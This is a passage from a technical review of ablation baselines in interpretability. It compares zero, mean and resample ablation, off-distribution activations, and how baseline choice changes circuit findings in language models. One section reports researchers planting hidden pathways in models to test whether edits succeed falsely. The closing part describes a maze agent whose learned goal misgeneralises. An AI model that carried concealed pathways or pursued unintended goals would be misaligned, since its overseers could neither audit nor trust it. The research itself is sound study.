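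An average can also fall outside the set of activations the model naturally produces, just as the average of points around a ring falls in its empty centre. Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, found a curved set of activations in Llama-3.2-1B. They gave the model long lists of numbers drawn from a bell curve and recorded its activations as it predicted the next number. When they varied the mean from 300 to 700 and kept the standard deviation at 100, the activations traced a curve. Moving an activation in a straight line from the 300 end towards the 700 end raised the predicted mean to 500, but also made the predictions much more spread out. Moving along the curve kept the spread close to 100. Mean ablation of a whole vector can have the same side effect as the straight-line move, because the mean of points on a curve usually lies off the curve.

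### How far common interventions stray

Grant and colleagues measured divergence for three common methods. Mean-difference patching adds the difference between the average activations in two conditions. Sparse autoencoder reconstruction replaces an activation with the autoencoder's approximation of it. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns which directions encode a chosen variable, then copies the values along them from one input to another.

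Grant and colleagues compared the edited vectors with natural ones using the earth mover's distance, which is the average distance one set of points must move to become the other. As a control, they measured the distance between two natural sets. The distance was larger than the control for all three methods, even though such edits often change the model's behaviour as intended. They stress that the result shows only that divergence is common and doesn't make the methods invalid.

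None of the three is exactly an ablation, but DAS comes close because it amounts to counterfactual ablation along learned directions. The autoencoder result also matters for ablating latents, because swapping in the reconstruction changes the activation before any latent is set to zero. The right comparison is therefore with the intact reconstruction. Changing latents one at a time can also produce combinations that do not otherwise occur. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, from 2024, found that a "bag of SAE latents" with no internal structure could not mimic real activations.

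### When divergence matters

Some divergence has no effect on the output. If the next layer multiplies its input h by a weight matrix W, and an edit adds a vector d with Wd = 0, then W(h + d) = Wh and nothing downstream changes. Grant and colleagues call such divergence harmless to many claims. They call divergence pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs but affects behaviour after the edit. Whether divergence counts as harmless depends on the claim being tested. An edit that leaves Wh unchanged can still alter the individual products of weights and activations, so it could mislead someone studying those products.

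In their worked example, a hidden pathway produces a false confirmation. A small network classifies four-number activations as A or B by adding up three hidden units, and answers A if the sum is above zero. Class A consists of (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and class B of (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). Two of the hidden units detect class A. The third computes

max(0, x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄),

which is zero for all four activations. An experimenter now adds the mean difference between the classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to the class B activation (0, 0, 1, 0). The result is (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). Both normal detectors stay at zero, but the third unit rises to 0.5 and the network answers A. The experimenter expected that answer and may conclude that the edit worked through the network's usual way of recognising class A, which it did not.

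A check of individual values would catch this case, because x₄ is never −0.5 on natural inputs. Another of their examples would pass that check. Let the output be

y = x₁ − x₂ + ½x₃ + ½x₄,

where x₁ and x₂ are always equal and therefore cancel. The activation (1, 1, 1, 1) gives y = 1, and (3, 3, −1, −1) gives y = −1. Copying only x₂ from the second into the first gives (1, 3, 1, 1) and y = −1. The sign flips to match the source, as if x₂ carried the decision, although the pair never affects the natural output. Grant and colleagues consider such exact cancellation unlikely in practical models.

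In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters to test whether researchers could detect them. The pathways stayed inactive on every test prompt. Switching them off showed which successful edits had depended on them. One version spread its effect over 128 neurons and kept each neuron within its natural range, so only the combination was abnormal.

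Distance from the nearest natural activation was a poor warning sign that an edit had succeeded falsely, through a planted pathway. The researchers measured how often a false success was further away than a genuine one, which would be 0.5 by chance. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", the scores were between 0.21 and 0.46, so the false successes were usually closer to natural activations, perhaps because a small edit was enough to trigger the planted pathway.

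Liu and Chen had more success examining later neurons. They reran each edit while forcing those neurons to stay within the ranges they have on natural inputs with the same answer, then measured how much of the decision disappeared. This measure scored 0.82 to 1.00 when the pathway drove individual neurons out of range. In the three larger models, it scored only 0.39 to 0.70 when each neuron stayed in range but their combination was abnormal. A variant that also moved later activations towards natural combinations helped in only some models and tasks.

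In the unmodified models, the range check flagged at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions. This is good evidence that, at least on the tasks tested, such interventions rarely succeed by pushing individual later neurons out of range. The check caught at most 2.6% of planted abnormal combinations of activations, however, so its low flag rate is almost no evidence about whether interventions succeed by producing such combinations.

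These results are a reason not to label patches automatically by distance and effect size. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score responses, flags a patched activation if its Mahalanobis distance from the natural ones exceeds 2. This distance accounts for correlations, so it would catch the mismatched pair with a correlation of 0.99. The library then labels a flagged patch pernicious if its effect is at least 10% of the original difference, but a large effect can come from the normal mechanism. The distance threshold also looks too low. Under the library's formula, the squared distance of natural activations equals the number of dimensions on average, so an ordinary 64-dimensional head output would have a distance of about 8.

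### Training an edit to stay close

An experimenter who uses training to find which directions to edit can also penalise edited activations that diverge from natural ones. Grant and colleagues added such a penalty, called the counterfactual latent loss, to DAS. If the edit should produce an activation for a plural subject in the past tense, for example, the method averages natural activations that have both properties, and the loss pulls the edited activation towards that average in both distance and direction.

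The first test used a language model with 7 billion parameters. A small penalty reduced divergence, and the edits still produced the intended behaviour as often as before. A second test used a small network with artificial data and applied the penalty only along the directions carrying the variables. Training on this penalty alone reduced the earth mover's distance from 0.032 to 0.007. Accuracy was about 99.7% with the usual loss and 99.9% with this penalty. The learned directions also worked better on classes outside the training set.

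The loss reduces every kind of divergence along those directions, harmless or not, and Grant and colleagues warn that it cannot guarantee there are no hidden pathways. The loss also requires natural activations that show what the edit should look like. This works when an experimenter wants the activation for a singular subject, but there may be no natural example of a unit that carries no information.

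Without such a penalty, training can select hidden pathways. On the pronoun task, Liu and Chen found that when a planted pathway drove neurons out of range, 81% to 100% of DAS's successes used that pathway. In GPT-2, penalising unusual activations in later layers cut the share from nearly all to under 5%. But when they barred DAS from the directions that carried the real signal, most of its remaining successes on this task still used the planted pathways. Optimal ablation uses the same kind of search to find its constant, so it may face a similar risk.

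### A generative model of activations

Another approach is to learn what natural activations look like and move any edited activation back towards them. Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained a diffusion model for this purpose in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*. A diffusion model learns to remove random noise from examples until they resemble its training data. They trained theirs on a billion residual stream vectors from the middle layer of a Llama model processing web text.

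To correct an edited activation z, the method first rescales it and mixes it with random noise ε:

z_t = (1 − t)z + tε.

The method usually uses t = 0.5, which gives equal weight to the edited activation and the noise. The diffusion model then removes the noise in 20 small steps, and the result replaces the edited activation. More noise allows larger corrections but preserves less of the edit.

The diffusion model learned the distribution of real activations fairly well. For the 1-billion-parameter Llama, the Fréchet distance, which measures differences in means and covariances, was 0.53 between real activations and those generated by the largest diffusion model. It was 1.99 for autoencoder reconstructions and 0.22 between two samples of real activations. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama, replacing real activations with noised and denoised copies raised the language model's loss by 0.05,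 compared with 0.20 for autoencoder reconstructions.

Luo and colleagues tested the correction on steering, which adds a direction to the activations to change what the model writes. They steered with 500 autoencoder directions, directions for three character traits, and a direction for positive sentiment. The correction generally gave more fluent text for the same strength of the intended concept, as judged by another language model. They also used the diffusion model to reconstruct activations and detect concepts in text. They did not ablate a unit in any of these experiments, so the results do not show whether the method would give better importance scores.

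The diffusion model's correction may not work for ablation without changes. The model uses the whole vector to infer what belongs in it, so if other directions carry the same signal as the ablated one, the correction may restore that signal. It can also change those other directions, so the experiment no longer isolates one unit. Luo and colleagues modelled each token separately and left out the token that marks the beginning of a text, where many massive activations occur. They suggest conditioning on the original activation to preserve more information when steering, but for ablation that would give the model the information it should leave out.

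### Activations that no prompt produces

A strict test of realism is whether any text could have produced the edited state. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proved that, almost surely, no prompt can produce a steered activation. A function is surjective if every value in its target set comes from some input. Prompts form a list, however long, whereas activations can vary continuously, so prompts reach only isolated points.

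The proof uses the squared distance between a steered activation and the natural activation of some other prompt. If the model's activation functions are smooth, this distance is an analytic function of the weights, meaning a power series describes it around every point. Such a function is zero either everywhere or only on a set of probability zero. Mishra and colleagues construct weights for which the distance is not zero, so an exact match has zero probability under random initial weights. Earlier work extends this to models that have had a finite amount of training. The proof covers both random steering vectors and the usual difference-of-means vectors. Even a vector chosen to force a match at one token almost surely fails to match at the next.

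Another experiment used an algorithm by Nikolaou and colleagues on three models with about 0.5 to 1 billion parameters. The algorithm tries every token at each position until one reproduces the given activation. It recovered the original prompts from natural activations, but with steered activations it failed at the first token for every prompt. The closest tokens usually spelled out the original prompt, which did not produce the steered behaviour.

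The theorem is too strict to help choose a replacement value. It concerns exact matches, so it would rule out even a steering vector too small to affect anything. An unreachable state can still be harmless if later layers process it as they would a natural one. The distances are more informative, because the steered activations were far from those of any token the algorithm tried, though Mishra and colleagues leave open how close other prompts could come.

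### Two units with the same value

The most realistic replacement for a unit is often its original value. Take the units u and v again, both at 9 or both at 11, and let the output be

y = u + 3|u − v|.

The second term is zero on every real input, so y equals u. If the experimenter draws u conditional on v, the draw must equal v, which is also the original value of u. The ablation therefore changes nothing, so u appears not to matter even though the network gets its answer from u.

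An independent draw of u leaves it unchanged half the time. Otherwise it moves u by 2 and activates the mismatch term, which adds 6 to y. Going from 9 to 11 raises y by 8, and going from 11 to 9 raises y by 4, so the mean squared change is (64 + 16)/4 = 20. Replacing both units with their values from one donor input keeps them equal, and y changes by 2 half the time.

| How the experimenter draws the replacement | Combination occurs naturally | Mean squared change in y |
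|---|---|---|
| u conditional on v | Yes | 0 |
| u independently of v | Half the time | 20 |
| u and v together, from one donor | Yes | 2 |

The score of 2 measures the information the pair carries. The independent draw removes the same information from u but scores ten times as high, because the network has never received mismatched values of u and v. The joint replacement avoids the mismatch but cannot show whether the network uses u or v.

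With an imperfect correlation ρ, the experimenter can see how much realism costs. Let u and v follow bell curves with a variance of 1, and let y = u. An independent draw of u scores 2. A conditional draw scores

**2(1 − ρ²)**,

because v already accounts for a fraction ρ² of u's variance. The independent draw also multiplies the variance of the gap between the units by 1/(1 − ρ).

| Correlation | Score, conditional draw | Score, independent draw | Increase in the gap's variance under an independent draw |
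|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | None |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 2 times |
| 0.9 | 0.38 | 2 | 10 times |
| 0.99 | 0.04 | 2 | 100 times |

As the correlation rises, the conditional draw removes less and the independent draw produces stranger combinations. Both draws preserve the unit's offset, so either is safer than setting an always-active unit to zero, but this does not resolve the trade-off between them.

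Conditioning on more neurons makes the problem worse. If the other neurons in a layer together determine a neuron's value almost exactly, conditioning on all of them gives that neuron a score near zero. If we conditioned on everything the network computed earlier, the replacement would always equal the original value, because the network calculates the neuron from those values.

### The same dispute about input variables

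Researchers who explain predictions from tabular data have argued over a similar choice. They often use Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the input variables by averaging each one's contribution over every order in which they could become known. Until a variable becomes known, the method needs replacement values for it, drawn either from its conditional distribution given the known variables or independently of them.

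Conditional draws can credit a variable that the model does not use. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) gives the example of a model f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, where x₂ is related to x₁. Knowing x₂ helps predict x₁, so x₂ receives credit. If the two are exact copies, each gets half the credit, whereas independent draws give it all to x₁. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019) defends independent draws on causal grounds, because setting one of a model's inputs does not change the others. Likewise, overwriting u leaves v unchanged.

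Chen, Janizek and colleagues argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) that the choice between independent and conditional draws depends on the question. They trained a model to predict loan defaults, then set each applicant's highest-ranked variables to their means. The predicted risk fell far more when they chose the variables using the ranking from independent draws, because that ranking identified variables the model used. They also simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. The conditional ranking identified more of those 40 genes, because it shared credit among correlated genes, and the model had used only some of them. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) recommends independent draws for finding out whether a model depends on body mass index or on weight.

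Researchers usually ablate a feature to explain the network, which favours independent draws. But the analogy with loans is imperfect, because an applicant may be able to change one variable and leave the rest alone, while no text can change u without also changing v. An independent draw therefore tests how the network is wired, and part of the result may come from a response that never occurs in normal use.

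### What the replacement may depend on

A replacement can carry information about the input only through the variables used to choose it. If those variables contain no information about plurality, for example, neither does the replacement. The experimenter may therefore condition only on variables that contain no information about what the ablation is supposed to remove.

| Question | The replacement may depend on | It must not depend on |
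|---|---|---|
| What is lost if the unit carries no information about the input? | Nothing that varies with the input | The text or any other unit's current value |
| What does the unit add to what certain other units carry? | Those units' current values | Later units, which may reveal the original value |
| What does a group of duplicates carry together? | The other replacements in the group, all from one donor | The text or any unit's current value |
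| What does the unit contribute to one property, such as plurality? | Properties unrelated to it, such as tense | Plurality, or any word or unit that reveals it |

Li and Janson's definition of total ablation covers the first and third questions, because in both the replacement is independent of the input. Several baselines from earlier sections are conditional, though the term wasn't used there. A separate mean for each position conditions on position, and the means that Wang and colleagues used for the name task also condition on the sentence template. A counterfactual pair conditions on everything in the text except the chosen difference. But replacing only u with its value from the paired sentence still breaks the match with v, so the experimenter has to replace both.

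Finding all the duplicates is harder in a real network than in a two-unit example. *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* points out that a measure based on information alone gives two identical neurons the same high score, even though the network could work without either one if the outgoing weights were adjusted. The before-and-after comparison in *Conditional Co-Ablation* can help, because a backup unit's effect grows once the primary units are removed, while an irrelevant unit's effect stays small.

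Replacing a larger group of units leaves fewer mismatches but makes the result less specific. If the experimenter replaces the whole residual stream at every position with a donor's, the state is completely natural, but the model gives the donor's output and the experimenter cannot tell which unit mattered.

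## How far the choice changes results in language models

Few researchers have tried more than one baseline on the same units of a language model, and most who did were checking a zero-ablation result in an appendix. In 2024, *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* showed that a circuit's score can depend on details as small as the number of prompts averaged to compute the mean. Later comparisons cover more models and tasks. Zero and mean ablation agree almost perfectly in some of them and support opposite conclusions in others.

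A high correlation between the scores from two baselines shows that they rank the units similarly, but not that the offsets are small or that the effects have the same size. For example, suppose every unit's offset is three times its standard deviation (r = 3). In the linear setting, each zero score is then ten times the mean score, yet the two sets of scores correlate perfectly. The correlation falls only when r differs between units.

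### One attention head and two latents

The sharpest disagreement comes from a small 2026 experiment in which one researcher studied induction in Gemma 2 2B. Induction is the ability to continue a repeated pattern, such as predicting B after "A B ... A". The researcher trained a sparse autoencoder with about 16,000 latents on the residual stream after layer 12, then gave the model 2,000 sequences that each ended in such a repeat. One latent had a much higher average activation on these sequences than on matched controls. To find out which attention head drove it, the researcher ablated the heads of layer 12 one at a time.

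| Head | Change in the latent, zero ablation | Change in the latent, mean ablation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −57% | +7% |
| 0 | −19% | +4% |
| 6 | −12% | +1% |
| 2 | About 0 | +14% |

Under zero ablation, head 3 stands out as the apparent source of the latent. Under mean ablation, none of these heads lowers the latent's activation, and no head in the layer changes it by more than about 14%. The researcher had half drafted a description of head 3 as the source, but dropped it after seeing the mean-ablation results.

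Those results are weaker evidence against head 3 than they look. The percentages appear to be changes in the latent's average activation, and mean ablation can hardly change that average. Replacing a value with its mean changes a linear readout by −wδ(x) on each input, and δ(x) averages to zero by definition. Suppose a head adds 9 to a latent on half the sequences and 11 on the rest. Replacing both with 10 changes the latent by 1 on every sequence but leaves its average unchanged, whereas zero ablation lowers the average by 10. If a latent stays active throughout, the change in its average measures the head's offset under zero ablation and almost nothing under mean ablation, however much the head matters.

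The reference inputs add to the problem because the mean came from the same 2,000 sequences, which all end in a repeated token. The latent seems to detect repeated tokens. If head 3 supplies that signal, it does so on every sequence, so mean ablation preserves the signal as part of the offset. This assumes that the researcher averaged over the final tokens, since pooling all positions would dilute the signal. Taking the mean from sequences without a repeat would remove the signal, and recording the size of the change on each sequence would show the effect of the head's variation.

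A second latent, which responds to parallel or repeated phrasing, fell by about 30% under both baselines when the researcher ablated head 6. Mean ablation can lower an average only if something in the computation is nonlinear, such as the floor that keeps latents from going negative. For example, if a head moves a latent's input equally often between −1 and 1, the latent is 0 half the time and 1 otherwise, so it averages 0.5. Holding the input at its mean of 0 lowers the average to 0. The second latent may have fallen because it fires on only some of the sequences. Even if that is not the reason, the drop suggests that variation in head 6's output affects this latent.

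The experiment used one layer and artificial sequences, and the researcher did not try resampling. The effect sizes come from one autoencoder, although the overall pattern held in three training runs.

### Where zero and the mean agree

Li and Subramani made the broadest comparison. After testing circuits for six tasks, including addition and multiple-choice science questions, in five models with roughly 2 to 4 billion parameters, they repeated the tests with mean ablation. They computed a separate mean for each token position over altered versions of the task's prompts, so the means preserved the task's format. In each model, they ablated each task's circuit in turn and measured the accuracy lost on all six tasks, which gives 36 combinations per model and 180 in all.

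EAP-IG and RelP, in the table below, are methods that use gradients to estimate how much each unit matters. Necessity is the accuracy lost beyond the loss from a random control, as a share of the model's normal accuracy. The specificity gap is how many more points a task loses when the researchers ablate its own circuit than when they ablate another task's.

| Circuits | Correlation of accuracy drops | Necessity, zero | Necessity, mean | Specificity gap, zero | Specificity gap, mean |
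|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks, EAP-IG | 0.97 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Heads and MLP blocks, RelP | 0.97 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| MLP neurons, EAP-IG | 0.86 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 29.4 | 36.1 |
| MLP neurons, RelP | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 26.8 | 30.7 |

For circuits of heads and MLP blocks, the effects measured with different baselines agree in average size as well as in order. This may be partly because the intervention is so large. In Gemma 2 2B, an average EAP-IG circuit at this threshold contains 20 to 24 of the model's 26 MLP blocks. Overwriting that many would probably reduce accuracy to near zero on any task, whatever the replacement, so no baseline could lower it much further.

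Results under zero and the mean agree less well for neuron circuits. In Llama 3.2 3B, the necessity of the RelP neuron circuits falls from 0.48 under zero to 0.39 under the mean, and in the instruction-tuned version it falls from 0.49 to 0.36. In Gemma 2 2B, the circuits' specificity gap grows from 17.9 to 29.3 points. These changes don't overturn the conclusion that neuron circuits are specific to their tasks, but they do change how the models rank on these measures.

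Under the main threshold, a neuron belongs to a task's circuit if it appears in the circuits of at least half the examples. When Li and Subramani raised the threshold to 75% or 85%, the correlation for neurons rose to between 0.91 and 0.98. The circuits also became much smaller, with a fifth to a tenth as many neurons at 75%. Offsets accumulate faster than variations when an experimenter overwrites many units, so results should agree better for smaller circuits, as they do here. But the stricter threshold also selects different neurons, so circuit size may not be the cause.

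Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, searched for attention heads that particular skills depend on. They zeroed random subsets of heads in Llama 3.1 8B and used regression to estimate each head's effect on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They then ablated the five heads with the largest effects, first with zero and then with the mean.

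| Benchmark | Points lost, zero | Points lost, mean |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 40.6 ± 6.8 | 36.3 ± 5.9 |
| Arithmetic | 60.2 ± 4.3 | 55.4 ± 9.4 |
| General language tasks | 1.0 ± 0.8 | 1.0 ± 0.5 |

The differences are well within the variation between runs. The two baselines plausibly agree because of what these heads do. Two of the heads account for most of the loss on GSM8K, and earlier research found that one tends to attend to the first number in a sum and the other to the second. Their outputs should therefore change from one problem to the next, so their contribution would be mostly variation, which both baselines remove.

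The comparison is limited because Bair and colleagues chose the heads with zero ablation. The heads that mattered under zero ablation also mattered under mean ablation, but the comparison could not find heads that matter only under mean ablation. Bair and colleagues had also set aside a few "universal heads" in the first two layers, whose removal damages many skills at once. Zeroing one of these cut the average mathematics score by 81 points and often left the model repeating itself. Another attends overwhelmingly to the token that marks the beginning of the text, and heads with this pattern often supply a constant. Zero and mean ablation seem most likely to give different results for heads like these, but they report mean ablation only for the mathematics heads.

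Similar results from two baselines are also uninformative if the baselines use nearly the same replacement value. In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) zeroed weights instead of activations in five models with about a billion parameters, and compared the models' errors with the symptoms of human aphasia. Setting the weights to their means gave qualitatively similar results. But the weights in a trained matrix usually average close to zero, so the two replacements were probably almost identical.

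### One mean for every unit

The evidence on offsets that looks most direct has the same problem. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* reports that zero and mean ablation agreed almost perfectly in the five models with mean activations close to zero, less in Gemma 3 (a correlation of 0.766), and least in GPT-2. This seems to confirm that offsets cause the two methods to disagree.

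However, for each grammatical rule, the researchers calculated a single mean, m, by averaging the activations of all units in all layers at the last token of grammatical sentences. According to the paper, they then set every ablated unit to m rather than to that unit's own average. In the five models with high correlations, m was almost zero, so both methods set units to nearly the same value and could hardly have given different results. The correlations do not show that individual units in those models have small offsets, because a unit that stays near 5 and another that stays near −5 average to zero.

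The random controls show a difference that does not appear in the correlations. For each of 67 grammatical rules, the researchers used 500 pairs of sentences to find the 1% of units that responded most strongly to it. They then overwrote those units, measured how much accuracy fell on another 500 pairs, and compared this with the drop from overwriting a random 1% of units.

| Units overwritten | Points lost, zero | Points lost, mean |
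|---|---|---|
| The 1% most responsive to the rule | 7.61 | 7.88 |
| A random 1% | 1.68 | 5.82 |
| Difference | 5.93 | 2.06 |

The responsive units look equally important under both methods. But the evidence that they matter more than other units is about a third as large with the mean, because overwriting random units with it does much more harm. In the five models where m is almost zero, the harm from overwriting random units should barely change. If so, nearly all of the increase comes from Gemma 3 and GPT-2, which would require a rise of about 14 points in each.

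A likely reason is that a shared replacement value does the most damage to units whose means are far from it. If m is well above zero and most units have means near zero, m is a worse replacement for them than zero is. The experiment therefore supports only the narrow claim that two baselines give similar results when their replacement values are nearly equal. Testing the effect of offsets would require replacing each unit's activation with that unit's mean.

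### Zeroing a component compared with swapping it

In *Beyond Importance*, Guo, Du and Chen (2026) compared zero ablation with a form of resampling. They treated each attention layer and each MLP block of GPT-2 small as one unit, which gave 24 units. They overwrote each unit's output at the last token of a prompt such as "Yahoo! Tech is owned by", using either zero or the unit's output on another prompt. They picked the other prompt from the ten that best matched the original in difficulty and in how much each layer contributed to the answer. The score was the mean squared change in the gap between the correct answer and a wrong one, divided by twice that gap's normal variance.

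On 500 pairs of factual prompts, the first MLP block ranked ninth under zero ablation and first under swapping. For the Yahoo prompt, swapping in the block's output from "Cologne Carnival can be found in" moved the correct answer from first place to 95th.

Guo and colleagues subtract the zero score from the swap score. They interpret a positive difference as a sign that the unit carries content, since the wrong content does more harm than none, and a negative difference as a sign that later computation depends on the unit being there at all. In the linear setting, the difference has a simpler description. With random donors, it is

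w²(σ² − μ²).

It is positive exactly when r is below 1. A theorem in the paper gives the same comparison for whole vectors, with error terms for nonlinearity and for imperfect separation of the two parts. So a unit with no offset always scores twice as high under swapping, because the donor's value adds its own variation. The doubled score alone does not show that wrong content is especially harmful.

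The first MLP block's swap score was 2.31 times its zero score, above the limit of 2 that this formula gives for a linear network. Matched donors should push the ratio below that limit, because they resemble the original prompts. Swapping scored 0.067 higher than mean ablation and 0.103 higher than zero ablation, which puts the scores at about 0.18 for swapping, 0.11 for the mean and 0.08 for zero. The mean did more damage than zero, although it is the least damaging constant in a linear network, so later layers probably respond nonlinearly to this block.

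On Wang and colleagues' name task, the difference for the same block was negative, and late attention layers had the largest positive differences. The block's weights are the same on both tasks, but the inputs and the answers that the score compares are different. For a unit that is a whole vector, r therefore has to be computed along the direction that affects the task's output. A block can have a large offset in that direction on one task and a small one on another.

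The choice of donor mattered as much as the choice between swapping and zeroing. Guo and colleagues used a smaller set of facts and varied whether the two prompts shared a subject (such as a person) or a relation (such as citizenship).

| Donor prompt | Swap score, first MLP block |
|---|---|
| Different subject and relation | 0.214 |
| Same subject, different relation | 0.172 |
| Same relation, different subject | 0.081 |

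The block appears to carry mainly the relation. The pattern was reversed for a late attention layer, where a shared subject lowered the score from 0.067 to 0.014.

Guo and colleagues then tested each ranking by keeping its two highest-ranked units and zeroing the other 22. The swap ranking preserved 70.0% accuracy and the zero ranking 57.4%. So even in a test that used zeroing, scores from zeroing units one at a time were a worse guide to which units to keep.

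### Removing a circuit and keeping only the circuit

The largest measured difference between baselines comes from sufficiency tests. *Through the Looking Glass* divided a 12-layer model with the GPT-2 small architecture into 46,080 components, each a single MLP neuron or a single attention-head channel. It selected the components that add most to the predicted token's score, then overwrote either those components or all the others, using each of three baselines.

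| Baseline | Prediction changes when the circuit is overwritten | Prediction survives when everything else is overwritten |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 81% | 33% |
| Mean | 74% | 5% |
| Resample | 75% | 3% |

Necessity scores differ by at most seven points across baselines, because every baseline removes the large contributions that the method selected. Sufficiency scores for the same circuits differ by thirty points.

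The paper attributes the high score under zeroing to the loss of contributions that oppose the predicted token, which in this model add up to about 20 times the net score. But zeroing everything outside the circuit also removes many contributions that support the token, so the score depends on the balance between the two. It also depends on the other candidate tokens, which lose most of their own support.

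Suppose the scores of the right token and its closest rival come from these contributions.

| Source | Right token | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| The circuit | +6 | +2 |
| Everything else, on this input | −1 | +2 |
| Everything else, averaged over other inputs | −2 | +3 |

The intact model gives the right token a score of 5 and its rival a score of 4. Setting everything outside the circuit to zero changes the scores to 6 and 2, so the circuit alone appears to favour the right token more strongly than the whole model does. This happens because the method chose the circuit's members for supporting the right token, so removing the rest tends to lower the rival's score more. Setting everything outside the circuit to its average instead gives 4 and 5, which makes the rival the model's top choice. The average values favour the right token less than the original values do because other inputs usually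 call for other tokens. Resampling, which takes values from another input, has the same average effect on the scores as using the mean, but it also adds false information from that input.

In a real network, overwriting everything outside the circuit also changes the inputs to the circuit's parts, which can stop them from working. This helps explain why only a third of predictions stay the same even under the favorable baseline.

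In a related test, the model still predicted the same token 12% of the time when the experiment zeroed every component at that position, leaving only the current token's embedding. A sufficiency score under zero ablation needs this kind of baseline, because some predictions survive without any circuit. After excluding those predictions, a search found sets of components that preserved the answer, with a median size of eight. Random sets of eight never preserved it in 115 attempts, so zeroing does not make every set look sufficient.

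Another check replaced the removed components with a fixed linear function of each layer's input. This function accounts for about three quarters of what a layer normally adds. With this replacement, another version of the search needed a median of 18 components, compared with 16 when the removed components were set to zero. This is good evidence that small sufficient sets exist whether the other components at the position are set to zero or replaced with roughly normal activity. But the linear function depends on the input and can carry information that a mean or a random donor would remove, so this test is less strict than using either one.

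The same work contains an extreme case of always-active units. In one of five successfully trained copies of the model, four attention channels in an early layer had outputs between 115 and 143 in size at every position, and each channel's output had a spread of only 0.002. When the analysis ranked components by their raw contributions, one or two seemed to account for 90% of a prediction. After it subtracted each component's mean, reaching 90% took 94 components. Zero ablation also removes the raw contribution in the linear setting, so it could distort a ranking in the same way.

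Constants are also common in less extreme forms. They make up about three quarters of the total contributions for and against a token in the main model, about half in GPT-2, and about a quarter in Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5. Removing them still hardly changed the ratio between contributions for and against losing tokens, because the constants supplied a similar share of both.

### Which conditions predict disagreement

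The evidence is strongest that the choice matters when a unit has a large offset that later layers use. Massive activations are the clearest example, because zeroing them destroys some models while mean ablation leaves those models almost unchanged. But none of the comparisons above measured r for each unit and checked whether it predicted the gap between that unit's two scores, so how well r predicts the gap in deep networks is still unknown.

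Sufficiency tests are the other case where direct evidence shows that the choice matters. The difference between seven points and thirty was measured in a single small model, but it agrees with the 2024 work on circuit faithfulness, where a circuit for recalling athletes' sports also did worse under resampling than under mean ablation. The size of the difference in much larger models is unknown.

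Results can also disagree because the reference inputs all share the feature under study. This is clear in the tiny compiled transformer because its correct circuit is known. For the induction latent in Gemma 2 2B, it is only a possible explanation of the disagreement, and computing the mean over sequences without repeats could test it.

The remaining conditions are conjecture:

- **Overwriting many units at once.** This should make disagreement worse because offsets add up. The neuron circuits fit the prediction, but no experiment has varied the number of units while holding their type constant.
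- **A fine-grained measure of the outcome.** Accuracy can hide differences that appear in a latent's activation or in the full set of predicted probabilities. Li and Janson used the latter and found that even single heads and MLP blocks had very different loss gaps under different constants. The pilot on reasoning heads used accuracy on a small benchmark, where noise was as large as the effect.
- **An older architecture.** GPT-2 appears to keep more of its contributions in constants than Gemma 3 or Qwen 2.5 does, so its results may depend more on the baseline. Too few models have been compared to separate architecture from size and training.

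Selecting units with one baseline and checking only those units with another can hide disagreement between the baselines. The second check can catch false positives, as it may have done for head 3, but it misses units that ranked too low under the first baseline to be selected. Guo and colleagues found the first MLP block because they scored every unit under both interventions before ranking any.

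## What the choice does to findings about goal-directed behaviour

Researchers also ablate units in agents, which are networks that choose a series of actions to reach some outcome. "Off" is harder to define for a unit that represents a goal, because it could mean that the goal is absent, that the goal is somewhere else, or that the unit's activation is zero. Each meaning requires a different replacement value, and the results can support different conclusions about what the agent is pursuing.

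Suppose a unit's activation gives the column of a maze that holds the goal, from 1 to 9. The unit is always active because every column number is above zero. Setting it to zero would place the goal outside the maze, and training never determined how later layers respond to that. If all columns are equally likely, the unit's mean is 5, which is a real column, so mean ablation could produce an agent that heads for the middle column as if the goal were there. Resampling would send the agent towards the goal's column from some other maze. If the unit instead counted columns from the agent to the goal, negative to the left and positive to the right, zero would mean that the goal is in the agent's own column.

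None of these replacements shows how the agent behaves when it has no goal. A direct test would substitute the unit's activation from a maze with no goal, but an agent that always has a goal never produces that activation. The experimenter can delete the goal from a maze, but that maze is unlike anything in training.

### Moving the goal in a maze agent

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) is an early example. It studies a network of 3.5 million parameters that steers a mouse towards a piece of cheese. Langosco and colleagues had trained the network by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns reward. In the training mazes, the cheese was always in the top-right 5 × 5 squares. When the cheese is elsewhere, the mouse sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top-right corner instead. This is called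 goal misgeneralisation, in which the agent still moves competently, but towards a goal that its designers did not intend.

The network has 128 channels about halfway through, each a 16 × 16 grid of activations that roughly maps onto the maze. The researchers inspected them and found 11 whose positive values follow the cheese's position. They replaced the activations in these 11 channels with those from another maze and checked whether the most likely action changed at the decision square, where the path to the cheese separates from the path to the corner. Across 200 mazes, it changed in 40% of cases when the other maze had its cheese in a different place, and in 11% when the cheese was in the same place.

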